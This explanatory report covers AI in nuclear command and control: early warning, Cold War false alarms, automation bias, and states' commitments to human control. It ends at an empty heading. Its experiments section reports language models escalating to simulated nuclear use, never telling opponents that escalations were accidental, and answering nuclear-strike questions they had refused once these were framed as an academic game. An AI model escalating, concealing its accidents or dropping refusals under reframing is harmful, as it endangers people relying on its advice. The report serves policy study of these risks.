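# Moratoria and binding rules on AI in nuclear escalation, and how they could be verified

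## How nuclear decisions are made and where automation enters

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Each runs a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, made up of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. Computers have been part of these systems since the 1950s, and armed forces are now looking for places to add artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, United Nations bodies and research groups have responded by proposing a moratorium or a treaty to keep AI from raising nuclear alert levels, sending nuclear threats or launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. No such treaty is in force, and *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)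 Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) found no legal framework that requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

The effect of such a rule depends on which part of the system it covers. Most of what follows describes the American system because it is the best documented. It comprises about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). China's network is simpler and newer, with less Cold War hardware to replace, while India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political capitals and assign nuclear decisions to committees. But the order of events is much the same everywhere. Sensors detect something, people and software assess what it is, advisers brief a leader, the leader decides, and the forces carry out the order. An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty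 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, so all these steps must fit within that time if the leader wants to act before it lands.

### Early warning

Infrared satellites would be the first to detect a missile attack on the United States, picking up the heat of a rocket's plume within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars would then track the missile along its path. Software filters the data and generates an alert when they exceed preset thresholds (a strong thermal signature, a ballistic trajectory). To guard against a single bad sensor, the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*).

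*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced this instruction. It divides warning into detection (is this a missile or solar glare?), discrimination (does it threaten anyone who matters to the United States?) and notification. It acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

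For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, commanders accept more false reports in return for faster warning. Operators of the regional network that warns of these missiles normally have to take two separate actions before a report goes out, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis or war. The strategic warning system has a stricter standard, but the two networks share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in the shared equipment could affect both.

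AI could speed up the sorting and combine data from many sensors at once. Whether that helps depends partly on the type of AI. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, distinguishes rules-based systems, which give the same answer to the same input and let an engineer trace why, from neural networks, which find patterns in data in ways that people struggle to reconstruct. A pattern-recogniser might give leaders extra minutes if it works well, but a bad one might report an attack that is not happening, and the officer on duty would have little to check the report against. For now, human operators release the regional reports, and the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, judges whether an event threatens North America.

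### Threat assessment and advice

Once a launch report comes in, software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target. It also compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help analysts judge whether the alarm is genuine. AI might better distinguish warheads from decoys, or detect changes in an opponent's behaviour that an analyst would miss.

The results then feed into decision-support software, which filters information, assesses threats or recommends options to the people who decide. American command centres already have programs that lay out response options and their consequences, run "what-if" simulations and track the readiness of forces without anyone having to telephone each base. Modern AI could also compose the options and keep revising target lists and strike plans as new intelligence arrives. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then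 head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that AI would be central to modernising these functions and that humans would still make the final decision on nuclear use.

Machine learning needs many examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common worry. It applies with more force to advice than to detection, because engineers can collect thousands of recordings of rocket plumes but not thousands of cases in which a leader decided whether to retaliate.

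### Escalation and signalling

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Much of it happens without any weapon being fired. States disperse missile launchers, send submarines to sea, put bomber crews on standby or issue threats, partly to show an opponent that they are ready to go further, which is called escalation signalling. The Pentagon's list of NC3 functions in effect includes this signalling, because its "decision-making" function covers consultation about the movement of nuclear weapons as well as their use.

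Software at this step mostly reports which forces are ready and passes warnings up the chain of command when preset thresholds are crossed. These warnings are internal alarms and do not themselves order any change in what the forces do. An AI program that monitors an opponent's bases could also issue the matching order, so that launchers leave their garrisons as soon as the other side's do. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) raises the related possibilities that autonomous aircraft or submarines from rival navies could react to one another until the encounter gets out of hand, and that responses to cyberattacks could be automated.

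A signal works only if the opponent reads it correctly, so automation creates a problem here that it does not create for an internal alarm. Officers watching satellite pictures of launchers on the move cannot tell whether a president or a program ordered the movement. They may not even know that it is nuclear, since many platforms and communication links also serve conventional forces. At this step, a person therefore has to make a political choice about what to tell the other side and when to stop.

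### Authorisation

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates the first written form of this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Military advisers may counsel the president, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they must then transmit and implement the order. India gives the power to a political council under its prime minister.

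American engineers and officers work to an "always/never" standard, under which the weapons must always fire on a valid presidential order and never fire without one. Erin Dumbacher, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that past safeguards were aimed at rogue commanders and technical mistakes. They protect much less against a properly authorised order based on bad information, which is where AI further up the chain matters most.

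Time pressure makes this worse. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands, so that the weapons are not destroyed on the ground. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", because they would wait until several independent sensors had detected the attack. Su and colleagues consider this label misleading, since the missiles would still launch before any incoming warhead had exploded. The United States keeps this option, outside analysts say Russia has it too, and American officials suspect that China is moving towards it.

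Nuclear-armed neighbours have even less time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too short for a committee to deliberate, which gives a government in that position a strong reason to want faster machines.

### Execution, and the case of Perimeter

After the decision, software composes and authenticates the launch message, and a redundant network carries it. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines, and relay aircraft take over if the ground stations fail. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help route messages around damage and jamming faster than any human operator could. This use seems fairly benign, provided the program can only carry an order and not create one. Crews in silos, submarines and aircraft then act on the message.

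As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating this last stage. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers nicknamed the "Dead Hand", went on duty in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman reconstructed it in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009), with help from a former Soviet officer who had worked on it. Soviet planners feared that an American first strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. According to Hoffman, they considered a fully automatic system but rejected it.

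The system they built instead worked in stages. In a crisis, the leadership would switch it on, in effect giving permission to launch in advance. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether its links to the military command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the decision to launch would fall to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they had chosen to launch, special rockets would have flown across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

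The commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. How much the present version leaves to its crew is not public. In a 2024 interview, Karakaev called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, saying the technology needed more study. This was a technical judgement that he could revise. Su and colleagues report that no autonomous nuclear weapon system is thought to be operating anywhere, though they note concern about Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing.

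### Launching, signalling and shaping belief

Automated escalation is a move toward nuclear use, whether a launch or a signal, that software makes without a person authorising that particular move. Most people who hear of AI and nuclear weapons picture a machine that launches, like Perimeter. Such a machine is the easiest to ban because almost nobody defends it in public. A machine that signals is harder to ban because it fires nothing and a government can describe it as a way of protecting its forces. But it can commit the state to a confrontation before any leader has chosen one.

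Erskine and Miller distinguish AI systems that act on their own from decision-support systems, which shape what leaders believe but leave the final decision to humans. They worry that decision-support systems invite automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. They think fluent language models make this bias worse because users mistake the output for the product of reasoning and judgement. A president with ten minutes to decide and a screen showing a 95% likelihood of attack has full legal power not to act on it, but that power may mean little in practice.

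One can argue that leaders have always depended on instruments and on staff who summarise the readings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear operations for decades. Human staff also make errors, and a ban on AI in early warning would give up any accuracy it might add. These are good arguments against banning all decision support, but weaker ones for leaving it unrestricted, because older programs mostly calculated where a missile would land, while newer ones may recommend a response.

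### Three meanings of human control

Almost every proposed rule relies on the phrase "human control", and governments use it for different things. Three meanings recur.

- **Control of the final launch decision.** A person, and not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used this sense in November 2024.
- **Control of every action that informs or executes the decision.** This is the wider formula that Britain, France and the United States adopted in 2022, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.
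- **Oversight of the whole command system.** People answer for how the system is designed, trained, tested and limited, understand what it can do, and can interrupt it or switch it off.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) sets out the texts behind the first two. The third draws on the long debate over conventional autonomous weapons, in which states have asked that operators have enough information about a system and be able to restrict its tasks and deactivate it.

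The three meanings would place different requirements on a neural network that labels radar tracks as "missile" or "not missile". The first, control of the launch decision, would not restrict the network at all. The second would require a person to be involved in the labelling if labelling counts as "critical", but no government has published a list of what does. The third, oversight of the whole system, would allow the network to label tracks unaided, but only after testing, within set limits and with someone answerable for it. A state could therefore satisfy either the second or the third without satisfying the other.

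A human "in the loop" usually means that the system waits for a person to approve each action, while a human "on the loop" usually means that the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. States have not agreed on a definition of either phrase.

### An invented crisis

The following case is invented, and its times are illustrative. States A and B both have nuclear weapons, and both let software change the readiness of their forces but not launch anything. During a dispute at sea, B test-fires a long-range rocket.

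1. A's warning software classifies the rocket as a possible attack and orders A's mobile launchers out of their garrisons.
2. B's software registers the movement and orders B's bombers to scatter to other airfields.
3. A's software counts the scattering as confirmation of an attack, orders submarines to sea and transmits a prepared nuclear warning.
4. B's software puts B's silo missiles on launch-on-warning readiness.

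The four-move exchange takes 8 minutes at 2 minutes a move, and 60 minutes if an officer on each side reviews every move for 15 minutes.

The rocket comes down on its test range in less than half an hour. In the automated version, all four moves are over while it is still in the air. In the reviewed version, it lands before B has finished considering the second move, and A's officers can see that nothing has hit them. The extra 52 minutes help because new facts arrive and each review gives someone a chance to stop the exchange. If each of the four reviewers independently had a one in four chance of stopping it, the exchange would get through its fourth move only about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Real reviewers would not be independent, since they would share the same alarming information and the same pressure, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

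Review can also delay a necessary response. If the rocket had been a real attack, the first fifteen minutes of deliberation would have used up at least half of the warning time, with A's launchers still in their garrisons. Military planners who want automated dispersal have this case in mind, and their concern is reasonable.

At minute eight both governments still fully control the final launch decision, so a rule limited to that decision would have permitted every step. Even the wider 2022 formula may not cover these steps, because it concerns actions that inform or execute a state's *own* decisions about nuclear use, and A's dispersal informs B's decision. A rule meant to stop this exchange would have to name signalling and alert changes explicitly.

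### Promises, pauses, resolutions and treaties

States could write such a rule in several forms, with different legal force. The weakest is a political commitment, a public promise that creates no duty under international law. A government can make one quickly, alone or with others, but breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Some public promises are legally binding, however. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric tests bound it legally because France had meant them to. Governments that want to avoid this usually say that a text is political or voluntary.

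A moratorium is a declared suspension of an activity, usually voluntary and open to later review. Most moratoria are political commitments rather than legally binding ones, although states could write one into a treaty. The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear test explosions since 1992 but has never ratified the treaty that would ban them. Moratoria are attractive because a state can pause before anyone has agreed on definitions or inspections. It can also resume without breaking any law.

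A UN General Assembly resolution records what a majority of the world's governments want. Outside the UN's internal affairs, such as its budget, the Assembly can only make recommendations. Every member has one vote and none has a veto, so a resolution on nuclear weapons can pass over the objections of the states that own them, but those states are free to ignore it. Resolutions can still start negotiations, and over time they can serve as evidence that a customary rule is forming.

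A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. Some binding treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, have no verification system. States can also withdraw from treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

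## What experiments and false alarms show about automated escalation

Nobody has publicly documented an AI system causing a nuclear alert, so the case for these rules rests on indirect evidence. That evidence comes from Cold War false alarms and from experiments in which language models play national leaders or people take advice from software.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command aircraft took off, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) includes future defense secretary Robert Gates's account of what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later told him about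 the alarm. An aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Software simulating a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live system.

On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed incoming missiles, this time in numbers that changed without any pattern. Duty officers grew suspicious and found that the sensors were reporting no launches. The cause was a failed computer chip. Three days later the machines produced almost the same information. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the second alarm before it reached a formal threat conference, but that some bomber crews had already started their engines.

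Officials could have very little time to respond to a warning. In another false alarm of the period, a warning system reported a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, which Hoffman also describes in *The Dead Hand*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Within about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors it was false. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had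 flaws. He later put his chances of being right at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket plumes.

These cases, often cited as proof that a human in the loop works, support that claim for launches but much less for alerts. After the June 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter, in a memo that Time later reported, that automated warnings might occasionally be misleading but that nobody would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. That assurance did not cover starting a bomber's engines, which can be reversed but which an opponent could, at least in principle, see. People took such steps, following procedures that put speed first, so a rule that merely required an officer to approve each alert might have changed nothing in 1979.

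It is also unclear how modern AI would have performed. A well-trained classifier might have recognised the 1983 signal as sunlight. It would probably have failed in 1979 if it had seen only the simulated data, which were designed to look like an attack. Petrov's best argument was about how a war would begin, which no sensor measures. Historians know of these cases because they ended well, so nobody can use them to calculate how often human doubt would fail.

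### The 2024 wargame

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) summarises for policymakers the first widely cited test of language models in this setting, a wargame. The researchers tested five off-the-shelf models. In each game, a single model ran eight invented countries that interacted over fourteen simulated days. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike.

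All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and without a pattern that the researchers could predict, and in rare cases a simulated country used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback, a process in which people rate a model's answers and the developer steers it towards the ones they prefer. The models are now several generations old, so their exact scores matter little. The full paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), also warned that officials might rely too heavily on a model's advice, a concern that remains more relevant than the scores.

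### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The experiment behind most of the recent headlines used newer models and a game specifically about nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

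Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to the destruction of cities. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

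Three rules matter for reading the results:

- The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game.
- Nine games could run for 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.
- Any action at the nuclear levels had a 5–15% chance of an "accident" that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one.

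No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate, and none ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, despite prompts to consider doing so. This last result is perhaps the most useful for hotline designers, since it suggests that software will not explain an accident unless someone designs it to.

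### What the 95% counts

Press reports of the study usually quoted a figure of 95% but disagreed about what it measured. In one passage, the paper gives it as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In another, it is the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Both can be true, since 20 of the 21 games is about 95%.

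King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and later quotes Payne using the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* describes a detonation in 20 of 21 matches. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%, which is close to the average of the three models' rates.

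| Level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |

The share of games with a nuclear detonation could be lower than the 95% reported for tactical use. Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more as use, but two of those actions are threats against cities, with no weapon fired. Ten times, the highest action Claude took in a game was one of these threats. Some of the 20 games may therefore have passed the threshold without a nuclear explosion.

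The accident rule also makes the count harder to interpret. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that in two of the three games that reached full strategic war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. Payne reports this too, but some of his summary figures still include the accidental moves. The post also counts by move instead of by game, and finds that no model went to tactical use or above in more than 11% of its actions, in the same tournament that produced the figure of 95% of games.

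Another popular figure has the same problem. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* states that opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, the 25% figure covers all nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals. For tactical use and above, the paper gives 18% in the main text and 14% in an appendix.

### What later models did

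The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used written scenarios instead of a game. It asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to recommend a course of action. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and asked every question five times, with the options in random order. They collected about 380,000 answers across all topics.

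Baidu's ERNIE picked a nuclear option least often, 8% of the time, and Zhipu's GLM most often, 23% of the time. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. These numbers look very different from Payne's, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In a single multiple-choice question, a model has no territory to lose and faces no opponent who keeps escalating.

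If an adviser built on such a model made a mistake, it would be far more likely to suggest a nuclear warning than a strike. Here too, a rule that covers only launches would miss the more likely mistake.

The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which could reflect a sensible reading of a weak state's position or a stereotype from the training data. Jensen and colleagues say their design does not let them judge which differences are appropriate.

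The language and framing of a prompt can change how a model responds to a question about nuclear use. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last round of a contest in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the victim could not retaliate. Some recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to answer when Touchent asked about a nuclear strike directly, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a developer's safety test is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do in a military planning tool, where the question may be worded differently.

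### From a simulated game to a real command system

Payne concludes that the "nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945, did not hold his models back. That is hard to conclude from his experiment, because under its rules escalating further than the opponent won territory and conceding could only lose it. In one scenario, he also told both leaders in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation, which, taken at face value, amounts to an instruction to attack.

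The rules cannot fully explain the models' behavior, though. GPT-5.2 mostly avoided nuclear use in its open-ended games against the other models and lost them, under the same scoring that supposedly pushed every model to escalate. Its reversal under a deadline seems the finding most likely to carry over to a real crisis, because a missile warning also imposes a deadline. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different and often more desperate storylines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

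*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate or bargaining was the most common result. Payne's games, by contrast, mostly ended in knockouts. His scoring rewarded knockouts, so the difference probably reflects the design of the games as much as the models.

A bigger gap is that no humans played Payne's game, and people escalate in wargames too. The American exercise Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it began. The most direct comparison comes from Max Lamparth and colleagues, who in 2024 gave the same US-China crisis to language models and to national security experts. As Jensen and colleagues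 summarise it, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario, but the game had no nuclear options. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which fifteen NATO attachés and senior officers faced a Russia run by ChatGPT. Because the people and the model played different sides, the exercise cannot show which would escalate more readily from the same position.

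None of these experiments tested anything like most of the software in NC3, which sorts sensor data and moves messages. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments are relevant to decision support, where a model might draft options for a tired official with little time. Whether a model's bad advice is dangerous in that role depends on what people do with it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of an AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic dangers of this sort.

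### People who take advice from machines

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents tried to identify a military target, then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The advice came with high or low confidence and was right or wrong at random. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew a lot.

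Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets showed less automation bias and better-judged trust in the algorithm. This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues caution that they cannot prove military training was the cause. The cadets were also answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit, which did not test how they would respond if woken at three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were on the way.

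The best evidence of the effect's size in working practice comes from medicine. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of clinical software and found that wrong advice from the software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A later review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for early-warning systems, because operators get less practice at catching errors as the system becomes more reliable. Petrov had the advantage of already distrusting his system.

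### The case that AI could lower the risk

People also reject correct information from machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode its identification. A rule that always favours human judgement over the machine's output would not prevent such an error.

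Software could also do some of the checking that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. People had to telephone other sites to learn that the raw sensor data did not match the displays. A program could compare the two continuously and flag a conflict within seconds. Fatigue and panic would not affect it, and it would not need any authority over nuclear forces.

A calculation with invented figures shows how improving classification might help. Suppose sensors pick up 10,000 events a year that might be missiles, such as test launches, fires and glare, and that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Software that catches every real attack but wrongly flags 1 harmless event in 1,000 produces ten false alarms a year. Better software that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 produces only one, which removes nine chances a year for a crisis to start by mistake. But the remaining alarm is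 still false about 999 times out of 1,000, and operators have now learned to trust the software. The improvement is worth having as long as they keep treating each alarm as probably false.

The LessWrong post on Payne's study suggests that future treaties might use AI as a check on human escalation, able to veto a move but never to start one. That would avoid the danger of a machine escalating by itself. But a veto conflicts with the "always" half of the "always/never" standard, and governments would also worry that an enemy could trick the AI. An AI that can only recommend waiting seems easier for governments to accept, though it would be a weaker check because they could ignore it.

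There is less direct evidence that AI would give leaders more time. Faster detection leaves more of a missile's flight time for a decision, time that Brzezinski and Odom lacked. But a government could use the saved minutes to deliberate or to launch its own missiles sooner. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that human decisions will remain central to crisis management even when algorithms inform them. It also finds that once two sides are fighting below the nuclear threshold, ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely. If that is right, some of the benefit of AI depends on what each side knows about the other's algorithms, which armed forces normally keep secret.

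## What nuclear-armed states have already promised

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly which nuclear decisions they will leave to people. France, Britain and the United States did so together in 2022, the United States and China in 2024, and India in October 2026. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed on a limit for military AI in general.

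These promises are political commitments at most, and none includes a way to check whether a state is keeping it. The actions they cover vary considerably.

| Date | Parties | Actions covered | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Political commitment | None |
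| February 2023 | United States, as a draft for all states | The same words | Voluntary; the final text of November 2023 omits the clause | None |
| 16 November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political commitment | None |
| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement of principle | None |
| 19 November 2026 | United States, Russia, China | No mention of AI; a future dialogue on nuclear risks | Political commitment | None |
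| 19 November 2026, as Bessent described it the next day | United States, China | "major military actions"; no mention of nuclear weapons | Spoken account by one side | None |

### The 2022 formula

The oldest of these texts also has the broadest nuclear scope. The three Western powers put it in a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would "maintain human control and involvement" for the actions quoted in the table, consistent with long-standing policy.

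"Informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that come before a decision, and "executing" extends it to the transmission of orders afterward. The words "critical" and "employment" narrow it. Only critical actions count, and the three governments have not said which those are. "Employment" is the military term for using the weapons, so an action has to feed into a decision about using them, not just one about readiness or threats.

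The word "maintain" suggests that the three governments were continuing an existing policy. If so, by their own account, the systems they had in 2022 already complied. These included American software that generates attack alerts at preset thresholds. Either the United States does not consider generating an alert a critical step, or it thinks the officers who assess the alert afterwards provide enough human involvement. In either case, it could replace the threshold program with a neural network and still say it was keeping its promise, as long as the officers stayed in place.

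One advantage of the formula over most of the later texts is that it never mentions AI. It applies equally to a neural network and to a forty-year-old program with a few fixed rules, so nobody can avoid it by arguing about what counts as AI.

Two of the three governments made similar promises of their own that year. Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. "Political control" describes who governs the weapons and gives an engineer little guidance on radar software. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human "in the loop" for the actions in the joint formula, and applied this to presidential decisions both to begin and to end nuclear use. General Cotton's assurance to the Senate in March 2025, that humans would make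 the final decision, was narrower than either American text from 2022.

The 2022 statement seems unlikely to bind the three states legally in the way that France's public statements on nuclear testing bound France in 1974, because a paper that describes existing policy is weak evidence of an intention to be bound. The International Court of Justice also said that it would read such statements restrictively when they limit a state's freedom of action. A judge following that approach would probably give "critical" and "employment" their narrower meanings.

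### The clause that dropped out in 2023

In February 2023 the US State Department tried to make the formula a standard for all states. It presented a draft political declaration on military AI, with twelve proposals, at a conference in The Hague. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes the nuclear clause, which repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly. The main change is that the draft replaces the three powers' "will" with "should".

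The final declaration, which the State Department published in November 2023 and dozens of states endorsed, omits the clause and has no other provision on nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that most of the governments Washington hoped to recruit have no nuclear weapons and so had nothing to promise. A state that endorses the final text promises nothing specific about nuclear command, and anyone who cites the "US declaration" for its nuclear clause is citing a draft. The 2022 statement is a separate promise by three states and still stands.

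Another proposal in the draft did survive in substance. It asked states to build military AI so that they can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This falls under the third meaning of human control, oversight of the whole command system, and could apply to software that moves nuclear forces. But switching off a system helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

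China has not endorsed the American declaration, but at the same conference it joined France, Britain, the United States and about fifty other states in a looser "call to action", which said that humans should remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Examiner.

### The United States and China in 2024

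In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that the United States would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one it had made with Britain and France. It got part of what it wanted from China on 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, based on Reuters reporting, says that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting echoed the point. The White House statement also said that both leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

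This was the first time the two countries had agreed on anything involving both nuclear weapons and AI. They had made little progress on either subject separately. Their official nuclear talks had stalled, and their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions.

Unlike the 2022 formula, though, the text omits "informing", "executing" and "all actions", and covers only the decision to use the weapons. China may simply have wanted wording that nobody would dispute. It may also have wanted to avoid limiting its choices on early warning. American officials suspect that China is moving towards launch on warning, and a state doing so would have reason to avoid promises about how its sensors and software work.

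Diplomats usually distinguish between using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for instance, forbids members to "use or threaten to use" them, which would be redundant if "use" included threats. By that convention, a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover threats, changes in alert levels, or anything that happens in the warning system.

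### India's statement of October 2026

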